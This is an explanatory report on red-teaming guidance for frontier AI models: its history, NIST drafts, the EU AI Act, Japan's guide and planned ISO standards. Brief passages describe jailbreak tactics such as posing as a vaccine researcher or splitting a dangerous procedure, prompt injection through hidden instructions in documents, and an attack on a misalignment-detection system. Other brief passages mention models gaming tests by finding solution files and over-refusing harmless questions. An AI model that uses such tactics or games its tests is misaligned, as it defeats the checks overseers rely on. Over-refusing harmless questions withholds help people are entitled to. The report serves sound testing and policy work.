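# AI red-teaming guidance and shared testing environments for frontier models

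## What red-teaming is and who writes guidance for it

Red-teaming an AI system means deliberately attacking it in a structured way to learn how it fails or misbehaves before someone with worse intentions does. The attackers can be people or programs. AI companies, government institutes and outside specialists all red-team frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available at the time. Their methods differ, so "we found nothing serious" can mean different things from different teams. Written guidance is meant to reduce these differences. In the United States, this effort goes back to the Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which directed the Department of Commerce to produce guidelines for red-teaming and to help make testing environments available.

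### From war games to chatbots

Armies had red teams long before computers existed. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace the idea to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red pieces for the enemy. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) instead ties the colour to the Cold War, when the presumed enemy was the Soviet Union. The RAND Corporation used red for the Soviets in simulations it ran for the US government, so the American usage may have revived an older convention. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Pentagon set up formal red teams. By then red-teaming was as much about groupthink as about enemy armies, and a US Army school at Fort Leavenworth taught officers to challenge the assumptions in their own plans.

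Computer security had already borrowed the practice. According to Majumdar and colleagues, the US National Security Agency pioneered red teams in the 1980s to assess the security of classified systems, and in the 1990s organisations hired "tiger teams" for much the same purpose. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that writes voluntary technical guidance, defines a red team as "A group of people authorized and organized to emulate a potential adversary's attack". *Red Teaming with Artificial Intelligence-Driven Cyberattacks* (2025) reproduces this wording. "Authorized" means the system's owner has agreed to the attack. "Emulate" means the team copies the likely skills and aims of a particular kind of attacker, rather than just hunting for any bug it can find.

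*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) contains an early proposal to apply red-teaming to AI, starting with AI-enabled hacking and attacks that fool machine-learning systems. Majumdar and colleagues recall that when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, few people in AI knew the term "red-teaming" unless they had a military or security background. Less than a year later, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to that time.

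In October 2023, the Biden administration's Executive Order 14110 defined AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". The definition adds that the testing often takes place in a controlled environment and in collaboration with the developer, and that dedicated teams using adversarial methods do most of it. The flaws can be harmful or discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behaviour, limitations of the system, or risks from its misuse. This definition is broad enough to cover a researcher who methodically probes a public chatbot for weak points without the company's knowledge, or a script that sends it thousands of hostile prompts.

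*AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* reports that some critics regard AI red-teaming as "security theater", a performance that draws attention away from reckless releases. A company will struggle to rebut that charge while almost any testing can be called red-teaming.

Specialists also disagree about how much of the security tradition still applies. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, argue that AI red-teaming is a branch of cyber red-teaming and should adopt its habits, such as written rules of engagement and agreed procedures for disclosing flaws. They reviewed 99 papers about AI red teams and 69 about cyber red teams. None of the cyber papers described a team exploiting an AI component, while the AI papers did not report the preparatory stages, such as scanning a system, that security teams treat as routine. Research papers are an imperfect record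 of what working teams do, so the real divide may be smaller. Others hold that AI differs in kind from ordinary software and needs its own disclosure centres and bug-bounty rules. Their view has strong support in a fact that Sinha and colleagues accept, which is that a programmer can often fix a conventional flaw with a small change to the code, whereas many well-known weaknesses of AI models have no known fix. For example, researchers have studied images doctored to fool image classifiers for more than a decade and made little progress. A red team that breaks an AI model may therefore find a weakness that the developer can only contain.

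Majumdar and colleagues instead criticize AI companies for testing a finished model, which they say misses the original point of red-teaming. A red team in the older sense would start before anyone had built anything and ask whether the plan was sound.

### How red-teaming differs from other tests

Suppose a person with no laboratory training asks a frontier model for help with a procedure for producing a dangerous virus. Several kinds of test are relevant to that request, and they measure different things.

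A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a fixed scoring method. Here it might be a few hundred multiple-choice questions on laboratory methods in virology. It produces a score that anyone can compare with other models' scores. But a model with a high score might still refuse the person's request, or be no use to a beginner whose experiment keeps going wrong. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 notice, automated benchmarks are particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources, but they cannot meet every evaluation objective.

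A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, regardless of what its safeguards would allow. Benchmarks are one way to measure this. In the virus case, testers might use a version of the model that does not refuse, give it suitable tools, try different prompts, and have biologists judge whether its instructions would work. Getting the model's best performance in this way is called elicitation, and without it a test can badly understate what the model can do. The Biden administration's Executive Order 14110 also used capability to define a "dual-use foundation model". The term covered a large general model that performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that posed a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, even if its developer had added safeguards. One of the order's examples was a model that substantially lowered the barrier for non-experts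 to make biological weapons.

Even a model that gives good instructions may not help this person much, because a beginner may misread them and can find a good deal on the internet anyway. Researchers study this with human uplift studies, which compare people who have the model with people who have only, say, a search engine. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced draft guidance for such studies on November 24, 2026, with comments open until February 22, 2027.

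A safeguard evaluation tests a model with its protections on, including trained refusals, filters on questions and answers, and monitoring that flags suspicious accounts. The testers play a user who has been refused and keeps trying, perhaps by posing as a vaccine researcher or by splitting a dangerous procedure into innocent-looking pieces. They measure how often, or after how much effort, the protections fail. The result means little without a capability evaluation. If the model can't provide useful virology knowledge, getting past its refusals yields a confident but useless recipe, but if it can provide a great deal, even a rare failure matters.

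Red-teaming overlaps most with safeguard evaluation, and some institutions treat the two as one. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) has a single entry for safeguard or "red-team" testing, which it describes as adversarial probing to identify vulnerabilities. Under the broader definition in Executive Order 14110, a red team could also find that a model volunteers dangerous detail to a student who asked an ordinary question, or gives worse safety advice in one language than in another. The two also differ in their results: a safeguard evaluation usually aims to estimate the effectiveness of known protections, while a red team may find one unforeseen route to a failure without learning how common such routes are. Guidance has to specify which result is needed, since a list of discoveries and a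 failure rate support different decisions.

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) describes penetration testing, a computer security practice, as enlisting experts to actively look for vulnerabilities in a computer system. It contrasts this with red-teaming, in which the team models an adversary and maps the weaknesses that adversary could use. In the virus example, a penetration tester would try to steal the model's files, or break into an account with special access for approved biologists, instead of dealing with the biology. Stealing the files can matter more than any clever prompt, because the thief can then remove the model's refusals. Sinha and colleagues point out that attackers generally target the weakest link, whether it is AI or ordinary software.

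An audit checks an organisation's conduct and records against a set of criteria. An auditor would check whether the developer ran the biological tests it had promised, whether the results reached the people who decided on the release, and whether anyone tested again after a fix. An auditor can do this without prompting the model. People use this term loosely too. For example, the Biden administration spoke of "auditing AI capabilities", which is closer to a capability evaluation.

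A complete testing programme also needs tests without an attacker. NIST (2025) combined model testing, red-teaming and field testing in a pilot of ARIA, its programme for assessing the risks and impacts of AI in realistic settings. GovCIO's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* explains that field testing shows how a system behaves with human users in realistic scenarios. It might reveal that a model refuses to answer a nursing student's harmless question about viruses, a drawback of strict safeguards that a red team has no reason to look for.

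Even the word "evaluation" has no agreed meaning. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science uses it for one set of tasks and calls the whole exercise a "testing run". It notes that others call the set of tasks a "benchmark" and use "evaluation" for the whole exercise. Two developers who both report "an evaluation for biological risk" may therefore have done very different amounts of work.

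### The bodies that write and use guidance

NIST writes most of the American guidance on AI testing, and its guidance is voluntary. Its work on frontier models is done by a centre that began as the US AI Safety Institute. According to NIST's *Guidelines* (2024), the institute published guidelines and safety mechanisms for the responsible design, development and use of advanced AI. NIST records that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. SSTI reported that the Commerce Department also adjusted the centre's priorities so that it would be industry's main government contact for testing and joint research.

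The third name came from an order President Donald Trump signed on September 29, 2026, which made "Super Intelligence", or SI, the federal government's preferred term for AI, as Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*. CAISI became CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found some agencies still writing "AI" in December. "SI" in a recent NIST title means the same thing as "AI" in an earlier one, not a more advanced technology.

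The changes in mission matter more than the changes in name. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still lists guidelines and best practices among the centre's tasks, now aimed at measuring and improving security. The centre also makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks", such as those in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It assesses foreign models and represents US interests against foreign regulation that the government considers burdensome. This remit clearly covers the virus example but does not mention discriminatory outputs, which the 2023 definition of red-teaming explicitly included.

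The British counterpart is the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models and also originally had "Safety" in its name. The two institutes jointly tested a model before its release while both still had their original names, and NIST lists further joint work since they were renamed.

Both governments belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, as do Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and Singapore. The members founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The network publishes shared advice on method. Its July 2026 document is for third-party evaluators, meaning testers who work for neither the developer nor the customer. The document does not cover red-teaming, though the network says it may take up the subject later.

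Developers also write their own testing procedures and control access to the models, so government testers depend on their cooperation. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover evaluations before release and other research. Developers therefore read the guidance, contribute to it and have their own models tested.

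### The two assignments in Executive Order 14110

Section 4.1(a)(ii) of the order gave the Secretary of Commerce, acting through the director of NIST, 270 days for two related tasks. The first was to establish guidelines, including procedures and processes, that would enable developers, especially those of dual-use foundation models, to conduct red-teaming tests. These had to include guidance on assessing and managing the safety, security and trustworthiness of such models. AI used as a component of a national security system was exempt. The second task, which NIST was to carry out with the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation, was "developing and helping to ensure the availability of testing environments, such as testbeds". The Biden administration defined a testbed as a facility or mechanism equipped for "rigorous, transparent, and replicable testing". The wording on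 availability did not oblige NIST to build its own facility or to open one to any particular group of testers.

The drafters made the testing environments a sub-item of the work on guidelines. It is practical to keep the two together because written instructions alone don't make results comparable. Two teams, each with two biologists and a security specialist, could follow the same instructions and spend forty hours trying to get the virus procedure out of a model. One team works through the public app, with every filter running, and fails. The other uses a direct connection that bypasses the outer filter, and succeeds. Nobody can tell from the results whether the second team was more skilful or just had an easier target.

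Teams with equal access to a model may still get results that are hard to compare. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that a provider may serve a degraded version of a model, because of compression or a software fault, and that test scores alone may not reveal this. It also notes that models sometimes reach high scores by searching for the answers online or by finding solution files left in the test environment. It advises testers to record the model version, the provider, the exact code and all the settings, since others may be unable to interpret or reproduce the results without them. A shared environment can hold many of these conditions constant, but teams also need a shared method. Without one, they may define success differently and produce scores that cannot be compared.

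NIST reported on the two assignments under one heading, together with a related task on benchmarks for harmful capabilities. On July 26, 2024, the last of the 270 days, it released a first draft on managing the misuse risks of dual-use foundation models and a free software tool, Dioptra, for measuring how certain attacks degrade an AI system's performance. In section 4.1(b), the Biden administration also told the Department of Energy to plan its own evaluation tools and testbeds, which had to cover biological, nuclear, chemical and several other kinds of threats. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, when the red-teaming guidelines were still unfinished.

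## What existing guidance documents ask for

Nine documents now bear on how developers should red-team frontier models. Only one is a law, several are drafts, and the international standard on red-teaming is still in preparation.

### Who writes the rules and who must follow them

A voluntary guideline is advice from an official body, such as NIST. Developers may ignore it, and NIST cannot punish them for doing so. A contract can still make the advice binding, for example if a hospital group buying an AI system requires compliance with a NIST document.

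Standards organisations such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) produce consensus standards. ISO's members are national standards bodies, whose experts negotiate the text before the members vote on it. A draft International Standard needs approval from at least 75% of the voting members (ISO, 2026). Following a standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it, but a company that falsely claims to conform may lose a certificate or a customer.

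A legal duty comes from a legislature and binds everyone the law covers. Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Companies including Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI have published their own safety policies, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, keeps a list of them. A company can rewrite its policy, and often the only penalty for breaking it is embarrassment. But California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and allows civil penalties if they don't follow it.

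The categories also overlap. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but signatories can use it to show that they meet their legal duties.

### NIST's draft on misuse risk

NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1) gives the most detailed American advice on red-teaming. NIST released the second draft in January 2025, days before President Trump revoked the executive order that had called for it. The draft also cites the National AI Initiative Act, which the revocation did not affect.

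The draft covers deliberate misuse, such as building weapons, attacking computer systems or generating sexual images of children, but not accidents. It considers only "marginal" risk, the danger a model adds to what people could already do without it. If a beginner can find the same virology protocol in a textbook, the model's ability to recite it adds little risk.

NIST wants developers to start this work before training the model, by listing "threat profiles". Each profile identifies an attacker, the harm, the chain of tasks that leads to it, and the tasks where the model could help. In the virus example from the previous section, the attacker might be a beginner working alone. The model could help troubleshoot a failed experiment but not obtain a freezer or a restricted sample. An appendix on chemical and biological risks suggests three kinds of attacker outside governments: an organised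 violent group with some funding, an individual with advanced scientific training, and a lone actor or small group with little expertise. The type of attacker matters because a model that is useless to a trained scientist might still help a beginner a great deal.

The developer then measures what the model can do. NIST recommends starting with automated tests that need few resources and moving to tests that need more resources if the results are worrying or unclear. To elicit the model's capabilities, evaluators can adjust prompts, add software that lets the model use tools, or train it further. If a real attacker could put more effort into elicitation than the evaluators did, the evaluators should allow for the difference when they interpret the results.

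The next step is red-teaming, which tests whether an attacker could get past the safeguards. The developer gives the team a clearly defined goal, a measure of success and an incentive to achieve it. When the real goal is too dangerous to attempt, the team can work on a substitute, such as asking the model for help making a harmless virus with similar properties to a dangerous one. NIST advises that the substitute should be at least as easy as causing the real harm. If the team fails at it, the developer has some reason to think an attacker would fail at the real task.

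A company can rarely hire a red team with as much time or equipment as the most dangerous attacker. The team might have two weeks, for example, when a criminal group could spend six months on an attack. NIST suggests compensating by making the team's job easier, such as by giving it extra access to the model or dividing a long task into pieces. The team should know at least as much about the model as an attacker would. The developer should also consider each level of access an attacker might have, from sending requests through an API (a connection for other software) to holding the model's files, and find the lowest level at which the team succeeds. Testing the model with and without safeguards, and again inside a finished product, can show which layer of protection stops attacks.

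For each exercise, the developer should record the risk in question, the team's goal, members and expertise, and the time, resources and access it had. A summary of the results should include the team's own interpretation. These records would explain why the two teams in the previous section got different results from the same instructions, because a reader could see that one team had bypassed the outer filter. But the public may never see them. NIST recommends publishing regular transparency reports with as much detail as is safe, and sharing sensitive material only with suitable recipients, such as national security authorities.

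Red-teaming results are supposed to affect the release. A developer should have evidence that a safeguard works before relying on it, and should consider repeating the red-teaming after adding new safeguards. NIST also suggests leaving a "margin of safety", since attackers will keep finding new methods after release. If the remaining risk is too high, the developer should decide whether to change or delay the release.

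The NIST draft's recommendations are sensible, but very few are fixed requirements. One company could give two graduate students an afternoon to test a model, another could give six specialists a month, and both could say they had compared their team with a relevant attacker. The draft sets no minimum hours, number of attempts or success rate to distinguish the two efforts. NIST describes its practices as examples that may not suit every case, and many recommendations begin with "consider". This flexibility helps small developers but makes the draft a poor basis for comparing companies.

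The draft's glossary repeats the 2023 definition of red-teaming, which includes discriminatory outputs and unforeseen behaviour, but its practical advice covers only people trying to misuse the model.

### What commenters asked NIST to change

More than 70 experts from industry, universities and civil society commented on the first draft of NIST's guidelines on managing misuse risk, which came out in July 2024. According to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, the second draft added three appendices, covering evaluation methods, chemical and biological risks, and cyber risks. NIST also put more emphasis on marginal risk, adapted the advice for developers who release models openly, and added guidance for other companies in the supply chain, such as cloud providers.

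METR suggested in September 2024 that NIST expand its guidance on capability elicitation and robust safeguards. NIST's second draft partly does this. It names several ways to improve a model's performance in a test, and the new appendix describes settings ranging from simple question-and-answer tests to physical laboratories. But evaluators still have no rule for deciding when they have tried hard enough. One team might stop after three prompts and another after a month of extra training, and both could report that they had elicited the model's capabilities. NIST also recommends evidence that safeguards work but does not specify how strong they must be.

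Other commenters could not tell which models the draft covered. Schuett, Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI submitted a response with the same title as NIST's draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. They estimated that developers had already released at least 180 models of the relevant size. They thought that few, if any, posed serious risks, so size alone was a poor guide. They proposed listing clear inclusions, such as models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and clear exclusions, such as models that only handle images. NIST kept the definition from the 2023 order and did not add a computing threshold.

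Schuett and colleagues also objected to basing release decisions on "risk thresholds", which combine the probability of harm with its severity. A company might decide to accept at most a one-in-a-million chance per year of a thousand deaths, but nobody can estimate that probability reliably for a new model. A capability threshold is easier to check. It might require a company to have certain protections in place before releasing a model that can guide a beginner through making a known pathogen. The second draft partly adopts this approach by asking developers to match expected capabilities with suitable protections, but it lets them choose both.

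They also asked for a "safety case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The second draft requires much less, only a record of why the developer judged the risk acceptable. A safety case would force the developer to state its assumptions, such as that no attacker will have more than a month, and a red team could then challenge them.

Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (2024) argued that the first draft overlooked the risks of AI agents, which can pursue goals with little supervision. Schuett and colleagues wanted advice on monitoring agents after release. The second draft's appendix includes tests in which a model works alone on a computer, for example to find and exploit a weakness in a remote server, but the draft's recommendations on monitoring don't mention agents.

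A related gap concerns models that misbehave without a malicious user. In *Comments on US AISI Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, called for future guidance on accidents and on misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. NIST kept these risks out of the second draft, but red teams have since started working on them. In October 2026, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal system for detecting misaligned behaviour and found several new vulnerabilities. NIST recommends red-teaming the systems that detect misuse by customers, but has no equivalent advice for systems that detect misaligned behaviour by models.

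Commenters also addressed how much confidence the guidance should convey. MIRI (2024) wanted NIST to be more explicit that evaluations are often inconclusive and can give false reassurance, because it worried that developers would trust weak tests. SIIA, a trade association for the software and information industry, wanted NIST to label practices "aspirational" where technical guidance was lacking. An industry group has reason to worry that customers or regulators will expect tests nobody knows how to do well. NIST did not adopt the label, but it added "margin of safety" to the glossary, advised developers to account for immature methods, and noted that current science may not allow them to meet some objectives fully.

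The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, proposed reorganising the document around a model's life cycle, from before training to incident analysis. NIST kept its seven objectives and included a diagram showing where they fall in that cycle. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) welcomed the extra detail on timing and the expanded advice for the supply chain.

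The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) called the second draft "a marked improvement" but wanted a clearer role for independent experts. NIST lists independence from the developer as one thing to consider when choosing a red team. CDT wanted developers to include outsiders in their red teams, consult them on threat profiles and tests, and give independent evaluators the model before release, arguing that employees have a stake in the outcome. It also wanted social scientists involved, since an expert on how criminals operate may know more about a likely attack than a machine-learning engineer does. Finally, it asked for documents designed for their intended readers and for stronger privacy protections when companies monitor users.

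NIST's second draft describes "close-match" tasks, which are nearly the same as what a malicious person would do, as an option when evaluators can carry them out safely. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) wanted NIST to discourage these tasks more strongly when they involve synthesising dangerous, transmissible biological agents. A harmless substitute gives weaker evidence about the real danger, but an accident with a close match could cause the outbreak that the test is meant to prevent. The centre also recommended studies of whether protections reduce risk, which a list of successful and failed attacks cannot establish alone.

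### NIST's other documents and the International Network

NIST AI 600-1, the Generative AI Profile, was published in final form in July 2024. It is a companion to NIST's general framework for managing AI risks. It is broader than the misuse draft, covering twelve kinds of risk, including harmful bias, false statements, privacy and dangerous weapons information. Its suggested actions include red-teaming a system against attacks such as prompt injection, in which hostile instructions hidden in a web page or document take over the model. It also distinguishes teams of ordinary users, teams of experts, mixed teams, and teams of people working with AI. Ordinary users may notice that a chatbot is insulting in their dialect, while biologists can tell whether its laboratory advice would work. The profile has no rule on how long either group should test.

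The draft NIST AI 800-2, from January 2026, is about automated benchmarks. It is mainly for technical staff at organisations that develop, use or evaluate AI. Its three main sections cover choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. A red team can use its methods for keeping tests consistent, but the draft doesn't explain how to plan attacks. The NIST centre that wrote it expects to produce voluntary guidelines for other types of evaluation.

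The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science built on that draft in its July 2026 advice for outside evaluators, which still linked to the initial version. The advice excludes red-team testing, even the parts that evaluators can automate, such as checking whether a model refuses harmful requests. It also excludes tests of agents, human uplift studies, tests of a model's tendencies, and assessments that need a specialist's judgement. For several of these, the Network points readers to other organisations' work.

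Some advice from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is useful to red teams, particularly on elicitation. An evaluator who keeps rewording prompts until a model scores well on a set of questions may have found wording that suits only those questions. The Network therefore recommends dividing the questions into three separate groups. Evaluators explore with two to five questions, refine their methods on about 70–80%, and keep the remaining 20–30% for the final measurement. The same precaution would help a red team check whether a successful attack works on new requests or only on those it practised with. The Network also advises evaluators to record whether safeguards were on, describe any attempts to get past them and the effects, and have people check a representative sample of any grades given by another AI model.

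NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) is the most general of these documents. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. The framework, NIST AI 200-2, sets out a four-stage method for designing an assessment around an organisation's own goals. The assessment consists of "events" and "tools" that produce data on the qualities the organisation wants to measure. The method can apply to anything from a simple statistical model to an AI agent. NIST announced the draft in August 2026 and took comments until October 6. A framework this flexible can help a hospital and a bank to design suitable tests, but their results may not be comparable.

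### The European duty to test

Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, though a provider can contest this. Providers must evaluate these models with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, including by conducting and documenting adversarial testing to identify and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office and protect the model against theft and other security threats.

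The duty took effect in August 2025, and the Act allowed the Commission to fine these providers from August 2026. Article 55 does not specify a number of testers, a type of access or an acceptable failure rate. A provider that does no adversarial testing is clearly in breach, but it is harder to say whether weak testing is also a breach. The term "state of the art" at least rules out relying indefinitely on methods that attackers and researchers have surpassed.

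The EU Code of Practice is more detailed. Providers can sign it and use it to demonstrate compliance until European standards are available. Those that don't sign must show adequately in another way that they comply. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that Appendix 3 of the code's safety and security chapter requires evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means the test measures what it is supposed to. If a model fails a hacking task, for example, the cause should be that it lacks the skill, not that the test software crashed. External validity means the result also holds outside the test. Reproducibility means another team could repeat the work and get similar results.

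The appendix also covers elicitation and attacks on safeguards. Signatories' elicitation must match what realistic misusers could achieve, which is a firmer requirement than NIST's advice to account for any gap. Signatories must give evaluators adequate time, access and other resources and, with some exceptions, involve independent external evaluators as well as their own staff. The Code still relies on words such as "adequate", so the AI Office will have to decide how much testing is enough.

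### The Japanese guide and the planned ISO standard

The closest thing to a complete manual is the Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety*, first published in September 2024 and revised in March 2025. For the revision, the institute red-teamed a system that looks up documents before answering and published an account of the procedure with examples of the resulting paperwork. The guide is voluntary, and the revised version is addressed to companies that develop or provide AI systems, especially the managers and executives responsible for them.

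The guide sets out 15 steps. The company sets up a team, finds money and outside help, plans the work, prepares a test environment, and agrees on whom to alert if something goes wrong. The team then studies how the system works and what needs protecting, and develops "risk scenarios" and specific attacks. It tries individual prompts before attacking the whole system, and keeps records throughout. Finally, it analyses the findings, asks the people affected to review its report, and helps to plan improvements, which the company later follows up.

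The Japan AI Safety Institute's guide stresses testing a system in its actual configuration, because the developer of the underlying model may miss problems that arise from how others set it up. Suppose an insurer uses a language model to answer questions about its policies, and one risk is that a customer obtains another customer's medical details. Testers could first ask the model for the details directly, then try hiding instructions in an uploaded claim form. If the second attack works, the cause may be the way the insurer connected the model to its records. Because the guide covers systems built on language models, it is more directly useful to the insurer than to a laboratory deciding whether a new frontier model could help someone make a weapon.

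An international standard is further off. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) registered a project in April 2025 to develop *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7*, which is meant to provide guidance on red-teaming all types of AI systems, including terminology, risks, attack methods, planning and reporting. The German standards body DIN still lists it as an approved work item, in the project entry *Artificial intelligence*. It will be a technical specification, which ISO uses when a subject is still developing and which needs less agreement than a full International Standard.

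ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025) adapts existing software-testing standards to AI. It is the only general testing document in its series that a red team can use now. A companion document will cover AI systems that take text prompts and produce text. Singapore proposed it with a focus on benchmarks and red-teaming, according to Smart Cities World's *Singapore puts forward standard for testing genAI systems*. ISO reports that a working group has prepared a draft.

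### Where the documents leave gaps

The table compares the nine documents on six points that a red team needs to settle. A dash means the document's stated scope includes no red-teaming provision on that point. NIST's misuse draft gives the fullest advice but leaves the amounts to the developer. Article 55 is the only binding text and one of the least specific.

| Document | Scope | Attacker effort | Success criteria | Access | Environment | Reporting |
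|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-1, second draft | Misuse of powerful general models | Match a relevant attacker or compensate; no minimum | Developer sets goal and measure | Levels from API to model files | Realistic use, with safer substitutes | Team, time, access and summary of results |
| NIST AI 600-1, final | Twelve generative AI risks | No minimum | No pass mark | No set level | Often a controlled setting | Analyse findings before acting on them |
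| NIST AI 800-2, draft | Automated benchmarks | — | Benchmark scores | — | Benchmark set-up | Analysis and reporting of scores |
| NIST AI 200-2, draft | Any AI system | Organisation decides | Organisation decides | Organisation decides | Organisation decides | Data on chosen qualities |
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, July 2026 | Automated tests, excluding red-teaming | — | Benchmark scores | — | Isolated, with internet off unless essential | Logs, settings and uncertainty |
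| EU AI Act, Article 55 | General models with systemic risk | State of the art; no minimum | No pass mark | No set level | Standardised tools | Record tests; report serious incidents |
| EU Code of Practice, Appendix 3 | Same models, for signatories | Match realistic misusers | Valid, reproducible results; no pass mark | Adequate for evaluators | No single set-up | Reports to the AI Office, under another part of the chapter |
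| Japan AI Safety Institute guide, 2025 | Systems built on language models | Set during planning | Based on risk scenarios | Chosen for each attack | Prepared before testing | Reviewed report, improvement plan and follow-up |
| ISO/IEC 42119-7, in preparation | All AI systems | Ways of attacking, planned | — | — | — | Reporting procedures, planned |

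## Setting the scope of a red-teaming exercise

A red team can find failures only in the system it receives, and it mostly finds the kinds of harm it is asked to look for. The documents in the previous section leave many of these choices to developers, who need not write them down. A useful guideline would require a written scope that covers six decisions: what the team will test, which harms it will look for, who the imagined attacker is, when testing will take place, what baseline it will use to judge added risk, and what it will leave out.

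### Six decisions to write down

A single trained model can have several versions to test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers two products with identical weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Fable has extra safeguards that block risky work in biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos relaxes some of them for vetted customers. There is also a "helpful-only" version with no safeguards. Anthropic tests Mythos to measure what the model can do and Fable to learn what ordinary users would encounter. It states which version it used, which readers need to know to interpret a claim that "the model refused".

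The scope should describe each harm in enough detail for two testers to agree on whether they have found it. For example, "privacy harm" might mean that a model recites a stranger's address from its training data or that it gives one customer's records to another, and a team would look for these in different ways.

The threat model describes the attacker and the route to the harm, much like the threat profiles in NIST's draft. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, one threat model for chemical and biological weapons covers people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, who want to make a known weapon. Another covers a well-resourced team that wants to develop a new weapon and would otherwise have to recruit one of a few world-leading specialists. Testing whether the AI can patiently troubleshoot suits the first case but reveals little about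 whether it can help with original design. Ee, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2024) say in *Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems* that writing down a threat model makes its assumptions visible, so others can challenge them later. Sinha and colleagues criticise AI security researchers for leaving their threat models implicit.

Testing early leaves more time to fix problems, but further training can change the model and make the results outdated. Anthropic generally tests several saved versions of a model during training and bases its final decision on both the release candidate and the trend leading up to it. Ee and colleagues want safety work to start earlier still, for example by removing research on enhancing pathogens from the training data.

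A baseline shows how much of the danger comes from the model. Ee and colleagues recommend a control group and cite a RAND exercise in which 14 teams of three planned a biological attack, some with a language model and the internet and others with only the internet. Eight experts judged the plans. Anthropic also uses an earlier model as a baseline. The company judged that Opus 5 posed no more chemical or biological risk than Claude Mythos 5, and it may skip expensive uplift trials for models that don't advance the frontier. This saves effort, but it measures risk relative to a level the company has already accepted rather than relative to having no model.

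When setting a scope, it is easy to forget to explain what has been excluded. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed the safety policies of twelve developers. Nine monitored between two and four areas of risk, such as weapons, hacking, manipulation and loss of control, and most developers did not explain why they had left others out. Cohere did explain why it rejected risks such as self-replicating AI, arguing that research on them was immature, so readers can assess its reasoning even if they disagree.

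### How instructions shape the findings

Testers often receive the scope as a set of instructions, and the wording affects what they find. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 earlier exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated. The instructions varied along thirteen dimensions, including their length (from a single sentence to more than five hundred words), how narrowly they named a risk, and whether they gave examples or defined harm.

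The researchers then ran a simulation. They started with five real sets of instructions, from Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, the security company Gray Swan and UK AISI. A language model rewrote each set for three kinds of harm (physical, psychological and harm to people's autonomy) at three levels of detail, producing 45 versions. For physical harm, the vaguest version named only that category, the middle one specified loss of life, and the most detailed added step-by-step instructions for making the poison ricin. An attacking model wrote 100 prompts for each version, and an automated method refined them for use against five models with downloadable weights. Another model graded the replies. Of the 22,500 attacks, 20,812 gave usable results.

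The table shows the attack success rate, here the share of attacks that got the target model to comply with a harmful request.

| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Detail about the harm | Low 18.3%, medium 16.1%, high 17.3% |
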